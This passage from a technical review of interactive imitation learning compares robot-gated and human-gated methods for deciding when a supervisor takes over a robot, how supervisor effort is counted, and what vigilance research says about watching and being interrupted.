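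The risk network's estimate can be fairly rough, though, because the network only has to separate risky states from the rest. It doesn't have to rank similar actions correctly, as a network that chooses actions by value does.

### Asking and handing back

While the learner has control, the robot asks for a takeover if

**Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, a_L) > β_h**

During the takeover, it hands control back if

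**‖a_L − a_S‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, a_L) < β_r**

a_L is the learner's action, a_S is the supervisor's, and ‖a_L − a_S‖² is the squared distance between them. The subscript h marks thresholds for switching to the human, and r marks those for switching to the robot.

The "or" makes it easy to start a takeover, and the "and" makes it harder to end one. β_r is also lower than β_h, so a risk low enough to avoid a request may still be too high to hand back control.

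The two hand-back tests also support each other. The risk network's estimates are unreliable far from its training data. A small gap between learner and supervisor suggests that the robot has returned to familiar states, where a low risk estimate is more reliable. For the same reason, a novel state triggers a request whatever its estimated risk, so risk affects requests only in states that are not novel.

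In this example with invented numbers, the robot asks for help if novelty exceeds 0.20 or risk exceeds 0.60. It takes back control if the squared gap is below 0.05 and risk is below 0.30.

| Step | Who acts | Novelty | Squared gap | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner | 0.05 | – | 0.20 | Learner continues |
| 2 | Learner | 0.08 | – | 0.45 | Learner continues |
| 3 | Supervisor | 0.09 | – | 0.65 | Risk above 0.60, so the robot asks |
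| 4 | Supervisor | – | 0.12 | 0.50 | Gap and risk both too high |
| 5 | Supervisor | – | 0.04 | 0.40 | Gap low enough, risk too high |
| 6 | Supervisor | – | 0.03 | 0.25 | Both low enough, so the robot hands back |

The supervisor acts in steps 3 through 6, and the learner acts again from step 7. Step 3 is included because the robot checks the request rule before it moves, so the supervisor's action replaces the learner's in that step. The robot also runs the hand-back test at step 3, and the test fails whatever the gap is because the risk, 0.65, is above 0.30.

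Novelty stays below half its threshold, so a gate that relied on novelty alone would have let the learner continue. During the takeover, LazyDAgger's test, which considers only the gap between the learner's and supervisor's actions, would have returned control after step 5, when the risk was still 0.40. A gate that reused the request threshold for risk would have returned control after step 4, when the risk was 0.50 and the learner's proposed action was still quite different from the supervisor's.

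### Thresholds from a chosen request rate

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger leave the designer to find thresholds by trial, and a good value for one task may not suit another. ThriftyDAgger instead takes one number from the user, the share of time steps α_h at which the robot should request a takeover, and works out all four thresholds from recorded data:

- β_h is the value that a share α_h of the risk scores exceed, among states the learner has visited.
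- δ_h is the same cutoff for novelty scores.
- δ_r is the average squared gap, after retraining, on the states where the supervisor acted.
- β_r is the median risk among states the learner has visited.

Suppose the log holds 10,000 states and α_h is 0.01, the value Hoque and colleagues used. The computer then sets β_h so that exactly 100 of those states have a higher risk, and δ_h so that 100 have a higher novelty. It recalculates both thresholds after every run, because the learner and its scores keep changing.

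Each score is allowed to trigger requests at the full rate α_h, so the combined rate can reach about twice α_h. On the peg task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. A user who wants requests at 1% of steps overall should therefore set α_h nearer 0.005. This setting does not limit how long the supervisor keeps control. The robot regains control only when its state is less risky than half of those it has been through, and this demanding median cutoff produced long takeovers. Hoque and colleagues note that users can change the length of takeovers by choosing a different quantile.

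A request rate reflects how available the supervisor is and doesn't measure how often the robot needs help. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators are on duty. Because each cutoff is a quantile of the logged states, a 1% rate puts 1% of those states above it, whether the learner is excellent or in serious trouble 10% of the time.

*ASkDAgger* (2025) instead sets the threshold from a desired *specificity*, which is the share of cases in which the robot does not ask, among those where the learner's action would have been right. When the gate would let the learner proceed, the robot still asks at random with probability p, so the overall specificity is the gate's own specificity times (1 − p). To reach 90% overall with p = 0.05, the gate alone needs a specificity of about 94.7% (0.90 / 0.95).

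Setting specificity limits how many needless requests the robot makes, so a learner that gets worse can ask more often without breaking the limit. The random requests add to the supervisor's work, but they also sample cases the gate did not flag, which are otherwise the hardest to check.

### AIM learns when a supervisor would step in

Cai and colleagues object that a state's novelty is a poor guide to whether a person would step in. A learner can keep making the same mistake in a place it has visited many times, and an ensemble will not flag it. AIM learns the gate from takeovers:

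1. For up to two runs, the supervisor watches and takes over as in HG-DAgger. The computer stores the supervisor's steps and the learner's steps separately.
2. A network learns a *proxy value* Q(s, a), which should be high when a supervisor would probably intervene if the robot took action a in state s.
3. The software sets one threshold on Q for asking and one on the gap for hand-back.
4. From then on the robot asks whenever its proposed action scores above the threshold, and the supervisor keeps control until the gap is small enough. The learner trains on the supervisor's actions, and the proxy value and the threshold for asking keep updating as well.

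A high value of this Q means that the robot probably needs help, whereas a high value of ThriftyDAgger's Q means that it will probably succeed.

The network learns from every state s in which the supervisor acted. For each one, the software asks the current learner what it would do there, and the network minimizes

**(Q(s, a_S) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, a_L) − 1)²**

The first term pulls the value of the supervisor's own action toward −1, since a supervisor would not interrupt a robot that did what they would do. The second pulls the value of the learner's action toward +1, but only if that action deviates enough from the supervisor's. The factor f is 1 when the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. In tasks with a few discrete actions, such as "turn left" or "open the door", f is 1 whenever the two actions differ.

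These labels exist only where the supervisor has acted. To cover the rest of the learner's experience, Cai and colleagues add a *temporal-difference* term, which ties the value of each step to the value of the next:

**(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²**

Here s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the highest value ten steps ahead is 1, this term pulls the current value toward about 0.90 with the paper's γ of 0.99. The value of a mistake therefore spreads to the steps that lead up to it, including steps where the learner was driving alone, so the robot can ask for help before the mistake happens. Removing this term made the trained learner much less successful.

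The threshold for asking, β, is the 95th percentile of the proxy values over states where the learner was in control. The threshold for hand-back, ε, is the average squared difference between the learner's and the supervisor's actions on the supervisor's data. The training formula also uses ε as the cutoff for whether an action counts as deviating.

### Why AIM's requests become rarer

As the learner improves, its actions fall within ε of the supervisor's in more of the recorded states. In those states f becomes 0, so the learner's action is no longer trained toward +1, while the supervisor's matching action is still trained toward −1. The values of the learner's actions therefore move toward −1 and, in Cai and colleagues' account, fewer of them exceed the threshold. An ensemble with a fixed limit does not adjust in this way because it never compares the learner's action with the supervisor's.

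The threshold β complicates this account because it is a percentile that the software recalculates during training. If all the values fell together, β would fall with them and about 5% of the logged states would still lie above it, so the decline must have other causes too. One likely cause is that new runs contain fewer of the states that rank highest in the log. Another is that the published algorithm computes ε only once, after the human-gated runs, so takeovers should end sooner as the learner's gap shrinks.

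Requests for help declined during training on a simple simulated road with curves at each end and traffic cones and a roadblock between them. After 2,000 steps, AIM's learner asked only near the cones and the roadblock. By 3,000 steps it no longer asked at the roadblock, and by 4,000 it no longer asked at all. ThriftyDAgger's learner was asking along most of the straight section at 2,000 steps and was still asking near the obstacles at 4,000.

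Cai and colleagues use two moments in a driving simulator to show how an ensemble's disagreement can differ from a supervisor's judgment. In one, the car in front suddenly turns right. The supervisor takes over, but the ensemble's variance stays below its limit, so the robot does not ask for help. In the other, a learner that has become proficient approaches a curve where it could collide with something. The supervisor judges that it can manage and does not intervene, but the variance exceeds the limit and triggers a request. In both cases, the variance is a poor indicator of how good the learner's action is at that moment.

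The paper describes the supervisor in these scenes as human, but its experiments used a neural network trained on 20 million steps of driving. In the opening runs, this network took over whenever the squared gap exceeded the limit, so AIM had to learn a rule of almost the same form as its own training labels. People seem to behave differently. In the *Q-OIL* data, they let single poor actions pass and stepped in when progress stalled. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real people, and it remains unknown whether the gate could learn when a person steps in from only one or two runs with that person.

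### Gates for larger learners

Training five copies of a network takes little compute when the network is small but a lot when it has billions of parameters. Several recent gates take their signal from a single learner or from outside it.

*Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Its gate measures the learner's error in removing noise from its own proposed action, and the robot asks for help when that error is large. In one example run, a charger slipped while a robot was plugging it in. The Diff-DAgger robot asked for help at 9.1 seconds. The ThriftyDAgger robot kept trying and asked at 14.7 seconds, after dropping the charger. The EnsembleDAgger robot had not asked when the run timed out at 25 seconds.

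All the gates so far depend on the learner, so designers have to retrain or recalibrate them as it changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by watching the task instead. A separate vision-language model looks at the camera images and the written instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in either of two cases:

- Over a short window of recent estimates, progress is trending downward and has dropped by at least a minimum amount. This catches a dropped object.
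- Over a longer window, progress shows no clear upward trend. This catches a robot that keeps missing its grasp.

The trend is the rank correlation between the estimates and time. It is +1 if every estimate is higher than the one before and −1 if every one is lower. The estimates 0.62, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.41 give −1, but so do 0.620, 0.619, 0.618 and 0.617, so the short window also needs a minimum drop. With a minimum of 0.10, only the first set would trigger a request.

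The long window is close to what people appear to respond to, because it detects a stall even when each separate action looks sensible. It detects the stall late by design, because the robot must first be stuck long enough to fill the window.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık tested Reward-DAgger's gate on four simulated tasks against five others, including ThriftyDAgger's and Diff-DAgger's. They scored each gate by averaging the share of failed runs in which it fired and the share of successful runs in which it did not. At its best setting, Reward-DAgger scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any of the others. The settings they chose in simulation also worked on four tasks with a real arm without retuning. Reward-DAgger runs a second large model alongside the learner, which adds computation at every check.

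*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reduces the effort a supervisor needs to respond to a request. The robot samples several possible actions and asks a clarifying question when it is unsure what the person wants. It requests a takeover only if none of the sampled actions fits the task. When the instruction is vague, the supervisor can therefore answer in words instead of taking the controls.

### Using the takeover to correct the request

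*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the information that arrives during a takeover to improve the prediction made before it. Zhao and colleagues observe that a gate can detect every failure and still collect poor data. If the robot asks too early, the supervisor spends much of the takeover demonstrating things the learner can already do. If it asks too late, the recording starts after the robot has gone wrong and may miss what the learner needed to see.

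The learner is a vision-language-action model, in which one part interprets the images and instruction and passes a list of numbers to another part that generates actions. The gate uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these lists vary across successful demonstrations. It scores a new state by the size of the part of the list that those directions cannot reproduce.

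Zhao and colleagues set the first threshold by recording the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and taking a high quantile of those maxima. With 100 runs and the 95th percentile, about five of the runs would have triggered a request. Their setting controls the share of successful runs that the robot interrupts, whereas ThriftyDAgger's controls the share of time steps.

After each takeover, the software checks the supervisor's first few actions in two ways:

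- If the supervisor began by undoing the robot's last movement, for instance by pulling back an arm that had been moving forward, the request probably came too late. The threshold goes down.
- If there was no such reversal and the learner would have done nearly the same as the supervisor throughout, the request probably came too early. The threshold goes up.

In any other case the threshold stays the same. Each change multiplies it by a fixed factor. With a step size of 0.1, a late request lowers it by about 9.5% and an early one raises it by about 10.5%. Runs without a takeover don't change the threshold, so one that is too high to trigger any request will stay too high.

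Once a supervisor takes over in TimelyDAgger, they keep control until the run ends, as ROVE's operators did, so a takeover can be long if the request comes early in a task. With the same number of supervisor actions, TimelyDAgger trained a better learner than the alternatives in most of the settings tested.

The reversal check assumes that the supervisor's first movements are a response to the robot's mistake. But ROVE's skilled operators sometimes pulled the robot's hand back because they were still getting used to its posture. If such a movement were large enough, TimelyDAgger's rule would count it as a late request and lower the threshold, so the robot would interrupt its supervisor sooner next time.

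## Counting the supervisor's effort under each design

Designers build robot gates to save the supervisor's time. Researchers measure that time in several ways, and the ranking of robot-gated and human-gated designs can change with the measure.

### The burden formula

In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden, following their own earlier work on LazyDAgger, as

**burden = C × (L + I)**

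C is the expected number of takeovers per episode (one attempt at the task). I is the expected number of supervisor actions per takeover. L is the latency of a context switch, which is the total time the supervisor loses in taking control and giving it back. The robot performs one action per time step, so L and I have the same unit.

Suppose the latency L is 10 steps. Two takeovers of 15 actions each then take 2 × (10 + 15) = 50 steps, the same as a single takeover of 40 actions. With no latency, the two short takeovers would take 30 steps and the long one 40. When L is large, the number of takeovers matters more than their length, which is why ThriftyDAgger limits how often the robot asks for help and allows long takeovers.

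The formula has no term for watching, so a supervisor who watches a robot for an hour without stepping in has a burden of zero. That is reasonable for a robot-gated design, where the supervisor can do something else between requests, and Hoque and colleagues wrote the formula for takeovers that a gate requests. But watching is the main demand of human gating and their main objection to it. Using the formula for both designs therefore makes human gating look less demanding than it is.

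One way to fix this is to add a term:

**effort = C × (L + I) + w × W**

W is the number of steps per episode that the supervisor must spend watching without controlling the robot. The weight w is the effort of watching for one step as a fraction of the effort of controlling for one step. Setting w to 0 gives the original formula, and setting it to 1 counts watching as the same effort as controlling. If the supervisor is free between requests, W is 0 for a robot-gated design.

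### Peg insertion

The most detailed effort figures come from the simulated peg task. Hoque and colleagues started every interactive method from the same 30 demonstrations (2,687 recorded steps). Each method then ran for 10,000 more steps, in episodes of at most 175 steps, with a person taking over by keyboard. The behavior-cloned learner received 45 demonstrations instead of takeovers, to keep the amount of data similar.

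The table gives the number of successes in 100 test runs without help, along with the average counts per training episode.

| Method | Gate | Successes in 100 | Takeovers | Supervisor actions | Learner actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | None | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 88.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 |
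| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 |

Only one of the three robot gates beat the human gate. SafeDAgger interrupted its supervisor almost four times per episode, and its learner did no better than one trained by behavior cloning.

Over the 10,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger's learner also received more supervisor actions than HG-DAgger's, 4,153 compared with 1,705. The extra data cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score also collected more supervisor actions than HG-DAgger, about 2,550, and its learner succeeded only 49 times. But the experiment does not separate the effect of asking for help at better moments from the effect of having the supervisor in control for longer.

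### How cheap watching would have to be

C × I is the number of supervisor actions per episode, which the table lists directly. The effort per episode is therefore

- HG-DAgger: **1.49 L + 20.3 + 97.1 w**
- ThriftyDAgger: **0.88 L + 43.6**

HG-DAgger's supervisor watches all 97.1 learner actions, and ThriftyDAgger's watches none. The two efforts are equal when

**w = (23.3 − 0.61 L) / 97.1**

Human gating is cheaper whenever watching costs less than this value of w.

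| Latency L, in steps | Break-even w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 38 | 0.00 |

If switching takes no effort, human gating requires less supervisor effort than ThriftyDAgger when watching for one step takes less than about a quarter of the effort of controlling for one step. If the switching latency is above 38 steps, ThriftyDAgger requires less effort even if watching takes none.

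If effort is measured as working time and the robot moves in real time, w is 1, because each second of watching takes a second of the supervisor's time. At zero latency, HG-DAgger then requires 117.4 steps of effort per episode and ThriftyDAgger requires 43.6. A lower w makes sense if the supervisor can do something useful while watching or finds watching much less tiring than steering.

If someone has to stand beside the robot for safety under either design, the effort of watching counts in both. This adds 60.0 w to ThriftyDAgger's effort, so the robot gate saves much less. The break-even point at zero latency rises to 23.3 / 37.1, or about 0.63.

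Step counts can also misrepresent the supervisor's time. During takeovers, the peg simulator paused until the supervisor pressed a key, so a person who thought for five seconds before each key press used no more steps than one who pressed at once. Watched steps went by at whatever speed the simulator ran, so each may have taken much less time than a controlled step. On a physical robot that keeps moving, the two times would be closer.

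### How far to trust the break-even figure

The averages cover only successful episodes because Hoque and colleagues left out failed ones, which often run to the 175-step limit and inflate the counts. This is sensible for comparing how methods solve the task, but a supervisor spends effort on failed episodes too. All 83 HG-DAgger training episodes succeeded, so its averages include every episode. ThriftyDAgger failed in 10 of 86, and subtracting the actions in successful episodes from the totals suggests that its supervisor spent roughly 80 actions on each failure.

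Totals over all episodes give a better comparison. HG-DAgger needed 124 takeovers, 1,705 supervisor actions and 8,295 watched steps, while ThriftyDAgger needed 84 takeovers and 4,153 supervisor actions. If watching one step takes w times the effort of one supervisor action, the two methods require equal effort at a w of about 0.30 with no latency and 0.25 with a latency of 10 steps per takeover, which is slightly more favorable to human gating.

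The paper reports 20.3 ± 15.6 supervisor actions per episode for HG-DAgger and 43.6 ± 24.5 for ThriftyDAgger, spreads wide enough that HG-DAgger could easily require more actions in a single episode. The 100 test runs also appear to come from one trained learner per method, and another round of training could produce a different gap.

Hoque and colleagues also tested simulated block stacking, in which an arm places one cube on another, and cable routing on a physical robot. The same calculation gives a different answer for one of these two tasks. The break-even figures below use averages over successful episodes.

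| Task | HG-DAgger successes | ThriftyDAgger successes | Break-even w, L = 0 | Break-even w, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Block stacking | 56 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Cable routing | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In block stacking, none of the robot gates beat the human gate, and the effort comparison is almost identical to the one for peg insertion. In cable routing, the two supervisors performed nearly the same number of actions, so the robot gate takes less total effort if watching counts for even a little. Cable routing is the only one of the three tasks tested on a physical robot, which makes its result more relevant to practice, but 15 test runs are too few to separate 10 successes from 12.

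Equal effort does not produce equal results either. In peg insertion, HG-DAgger takes less supervisor effort than ThriftyDAgger when w is low, but it produces a worse learner. The HG-DAgger supervisor acted in about one step in six. At that rate, collecting as many supervisor actions as ThriftyDAgger did (4,153) would take about 24,000 steps, and the supervisor would watch without acting for about 20,000 of them. Whether the learner would then match ThriftyDAgger's 73 successes is unknown, since the experiment stopped at 10,000 steps.

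These counts exclude the extra test runs that ThriftyDAgger's risk network needs. Over the whole peg experiment, these runs total about 50 and take up to 8,750 steps. On a robot that needs an attendant, they could nearly double the time someone has to be present.

### AIM's budget of expert-involved steps

Cai and colleagues, by contrast, count watching as effort in their tests of AIM. They give each method a budget of 2,000 *expert-involved steps*, which they define as steps that require the expert to monitor the robot. Every step of a human-gated method counts toward the budget because its supervisor watches throughout, while only takeover steps count for a robot-gated method. In the notation above, this sets w to 1 and L to 0.

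The comparison used MetaDrive, a simulator where the learner drives through heavy traffic, and MiniGrid, a small grid world where it must open a series of doors to reach a goal. PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) is an earlier human-gated method by a team that included two of AIM's three authors. Like AIM, it learns a value function from takeovers. Each table cell for supervisor actions also gives the total steps the robot took.

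| Method | Gate | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive supervisor actions | MiniGrid success | MiniGrid supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | None | 0.33 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 0.61 | 900 of 2,000 | 0.20 | 200 of 2,000 |
| PVP | Human | 0.62 | 400 of 2,000 | 0.34 | 200 of 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 0.60 | 2,000 of 3,600 | 0.38 | 2,000 of 5,600 |
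| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.58 | 2,000 of 9,500 | 0.42 | 2,000 of 7,400 |
| AIM | Robot | 0.82 | 1,900 of 7,700 | 0.63 | 400 of 4,400 |

AIM's learner came close to the expert that taught it, whose success rate was 0.84 in MetaDrive and 0.78 in MiniGrid. But in the MetaDrive comparison, AIM received about twice as many supervisor actions as HG-DAgger and nearly four times as much driving. With equal limits on supervisor actions or steps, the human-gated methods would have had much longer to train, or AIM much less.

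Which method takes less supervisor effort depends on w. In MetaDrive, HG-DAgger's effort was 900 + 1,100 w and AIM's was 1,900, so HG-DAgger's supervisor did less work unless watching took more than about 0.91 times as much effort as controlling. In MiniGrid, the efforts were 200 + 1,800 w and 400, so the break-even w was only about 0.11. The case for AIM is therefore much stronger in MiniGrid, where it used few supervisor actions and its learner succeeded three times as often as HG-DAgger's.

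Suppose watching for one step takes 0.24 times as much effort as controlling for one step, the break-even figure from peg insertion. HG-DAgger's supervisor controlled the car in 45% of the MetaDrive steps, so the average step took 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.24, or about 0.58, of the effort of a controlled step. An effort of 1,900 would then have covered about 3,300 training steps instead of 2,000. PVP's supervisor acted less often, so the same effort would have covered about 4,800.

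Two of Cai and colleagues' other results suggest that extra steps would have helped PVP. They measured how often the learner's action deviated from the expert's in states where the expert would brake suddenly or turn sharply. After 5,000 steps, the curves for AIM and PVP nearly coincided. They also trained learners from scratch on the supervisor actions that each method had collected, and for a given number of actions the learners did about equally well. As Cai and colleagues argue, this is evidence that AIM's requests are as informative as takeovers chosen under continuous supervision. It also suggests that much of AIM's lead over PVP in the MetaDrive table comes from counting the supervisor's watching as effort under PVP.

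The effort assigned to watching is an assumption about people, but the supervisor in these runs was a neural network, and watching takes a network no effort. The supervisor's 45% share of control under HG-DAgger in MetaDrive reflects the network's fixed rule for taking over. A person deciding when to step in might have controlled the car much more or much less. On the peg task, a person supervised HG-DAgger and controlled about 17% of the steps, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

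Success rates in the table average the best checkpoint from each of five training runs, which flatters every method a little.

ThriftyDAgger's results relative to human gating also differed between the two papers. Its learner beat HG-DAgger's by 16 points on the peg task but trailed it by 3 in MetaDrive, even though every step there counted as effort for HG-DAgger's supervisor. In each paper, the robot gate with the clearest lead over human gating was the one that paper introduced.

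### Other measures of effort

Other papers report a ratio of results to effort, which raises the same question about watching. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to assign a few supervisors to many robots and proposed a measure called return on human effort, or ROHE:

**ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)**

Return on human effort (ROHE) is (M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time), where M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. If two supervisors help four robots for 300 steps in total, and the robots complete 60 tasks, ROHE is (2 / 4) × 60 / (1 + 3) = 7.5.

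Human time here means the steps in which a supervisor steers or physically resets a robot. The model assumes that supervisors move between robots without delay and always know what is happening, so it leaves out both the switching delay L and time spent watching. That fits the main experiments, in which 10 simulated supervisors served 100 robots and could not have watched them all. The measure is less suitable for comparing one robot under a human gate with one robot under a robot gate. The fleet experiments also recorded how long robots waited idle for a reset, a drawback of robot gating that supervisor-centered measures do not count.

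For Reward-DAgger, Li and colleagues use a version of ROHE that counts whole episodes:

**ROHE = success rate with help / (1 + share of episodes with a takeover)**

A robot that always succeeds without help gets the highest possible score, 1. A robot that always succeeds but needs a takeover in every episode scores 0.5. Every takeover lasts until the end of the episode, so one that begins in the last second lowers the score as much as one that begins in the first.

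Li and colleagues compared only robot gates. The measure would favor a human gate because it does not count the attention a supervisor gives to watching. When a real arm stacked blocks, the first learner succeeded in 65% of its runs without help, and Reward-DAgger scored 0.667. A supervisor who watched every run, stepped in only for the 35% that were going to fail, and rescued all of them would score 1 / 1.35, or 0.74.

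The 0.667 is also an estimate of what help would have achieved. In the real-robot tests, a person judged whether the robot could still have been rescued when the gate fired, and the researchers counted the run as a success if so.

*Easy-IIL* (2026) uses only the effort side of the ratio and reports the share of all actions that the supervisor performed. In the peg task, that share was 17% for HG-DAgger and 42% for ThriftyDAgger, so human gating appears to take much less effort by this measure. The paper also reports the Raw TLX, a questionnaire score that averages participants' ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The questionnaire can capture the strain of watching, which the action count leaves out.

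Work on human gating has the same gap. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) used a loop based on HG-DAgger to train robots with arms, a torso and wheels on household tasks. Their measures of "intervention burden" include the time the operator spent in control and the share of each episode the operator controlled. Averaged over eight tasks, takeover time per episode fell by 72% over four rounds.

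This reduces steering time, but the operator still attended every run. Suppose a run lasts 83 seconds, the average for the four longest tasks, and the operator controls the robot for 30 of those seconds in the first round. A 72% drop cuts that to about 8 seconds, but the operator still has to watch the robot for all 83.

Leaving watching time out of the effort count matters less when Ai and colleagues compare human-gated corrections with extra demonstrations, because a person has to be present throughout either kind of run. They gave each approach 100 further runs per task, which takes roughly equal attention if the runs last about the same time. Corrections raised the average success rate by 68.3 percentage points and demonstrations by 32.7.

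### What a team should record

None of these measures is wrong for every purpose, but a team that stores only one of them cannot work out the others later. A log that supports a fair comparison would contain the following:

- **Who controlled the robot at every step, and what the supervisor had to do the rest of the time.** Ai and colleagues already label every frame as demonstration, takeover, the moments before a takeover, or autonomous operation. One more field could show whether the supervisor was watching, on call nearby, or free to do other work.
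- **Clock times for each takeover.** The log needs the time of the request, the supervisor's first command, the hand-back and the learner's next action. These give a measured value for L, which the ThriftyDAgger analysis leaves as a symbol. They also show how long the robot waited.
- **Every run that needed a person.** This includes failed episodes, resets, the initial demonstrations, and any test runs that a gate needs for training or calibration.
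- **Supervisor actions and total robot steps.** Readers can then see whether one learner simply had more data or more practice.
- **Success without help at several points in training.** A single final score cannot show how much effort either design needed to reach a given level.
- **A workload questionnaire after each condition.** The same people should use both designs, in random order, because skill at the controls could otherwise pass for an effect of the gate.

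Clock time matters because people can be busy without steering. In ThriftyDAgger's three-robot user study, participants using HG-DAgger steered for an average of 533 seconds, but Hoque and colleagues note that the method required their attention for the full 793 seconds of the session.

A team can then compare the effort each design takes to reach the same success rate. Suppose both learners reach 80%, with these invented totals:

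| Minutes of supervisor time | Human-gated | Robot-gated |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 20 | 50 |
| Switching | 1.5 | 10 |
| Watching | 100 | 15 |

The robot-gated supervisor lost 20 seconds on each of 30 requests and stood by for 15 minutes of test runs. The human-gated supervisor was already watching and lost only 6 seconds on each of 15 takeovers. If w is the weight given to a minute of watching, the total effort is 60 + 15w for the robot-gated design and 21.5 + 100w for the human-gated one. The two are equal when w is about 0.45. Publishing the three rows along with this break-even value lets another team apply its own estimate of w.

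## What watching and being interrupted do to supervisors

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes. The effort formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every minute of watching the same and assumes that a watching supervisor notices when the robot needs help. People who do something else until the robot calls them avoid this problem, but they have to work out what is happening before they can help.

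### Why watchers miss more over time

During the Second World War, British radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they flew. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, people watched a clock-like display and reported when its pointer occasionally moved two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring tasks.

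Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Watchers may detect fewer signals over time because they become worse at telling a signal from its background, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of attempts to separate these explanations. Watchers commonly become more reluctant to report a signal as time passes. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that their ability to discriminate usually fell too. Critics replied that when watchers raise almost no false alarms, growing reluctance can look like a loss of discrimination in the statistics. A recent reanalysis of a large dataset pointed instead to lapses, in which the watcher fails to respond however clear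 the signal is.

In a human-gated design, supervisors who grow more reluctant to intervene take over later in doubtful cases. If their attention lapses, they can miss even an obvious failure. Clearer instructions might reduce the reluctance but would probably do little about the lapses.

Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

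### Which robot failures a watcher is likely to miss

People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and a robot's failures become rarer as it learns. Klein and Feltmate reproduce decline curves from three laboratories, all at about 30 signals an hour. If a robot's runs last 20 seconds each, it makes 180 an hour. A robot that fails one run in six then gives the supervisor 30 failures an hour, the same rate as in those experiments, while one that succeeds 98% of the time gives fewer than four. Supervisors are therefore likely to miss the largest share of failures late in training.

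How long a failure stays visible also matters. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal is not brief. A stalled robot stays stalled, so a supervisor whose mind wanders for ten seconds can still catch it. A slipping grasp or an arm about to hit the table may give only a second or two of warning. Human gating should therefore work well for stalls and badly for fast failures, especially late in a long session.

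Speeding up the simulator to save watching time would probably make detection worse. In vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

The evidence on watching several displays at once is contradictory. In a 1963 experiment with three displays, detection fell from the first signal onward instead of after 5 or 10 minutes. Other experiments, with 6 to 36 signal sources, found little or no decline over several hours, although detection was never close to perfect. The National Academies chapter does not resolve the conflict, and the evidence does not justify a fixed limit on the number of robots one person can watch.

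### Losing track of a machine that usually works

A supervisor can also be watching and still not understand the situation well enough to act, which human-factors researchers call being *out of the loop*. Operators who control a process keep track of its state because they need it for their next action. Those who only monitor have less reason to do so, and so tend to be slower to decide what to do when the automation fails.

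*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that manual operators in process plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from automation at short notice doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

Bainbridge also argues that operators stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a problem called *over-reliance*. Managers sometimes respond by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A robot learner might do the same by repeatedly adjusting its grip on a slipping object.

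Later researchers tested whether more automation makes failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people did better on the routine task and reported less workload, but they did worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

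The 18 studies included few professionals doing complex real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They compared manual work with three levels of computer support for following procedures and found that operators handled failures no worse at higher levels. They concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

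Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in a plant valve and that the computer support kept working. They also point out that eight crews per condition were too few to rule out a real difference, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

A robot learner's mistake is a failure of the automation itself. The lumberjack model covers such failures, but the simulator study did not test them, so its results offer little reassurance to someone supervising a robot. The size of the effect is still unknown for trained supervisors of physical robots.

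### What a takeover request costs

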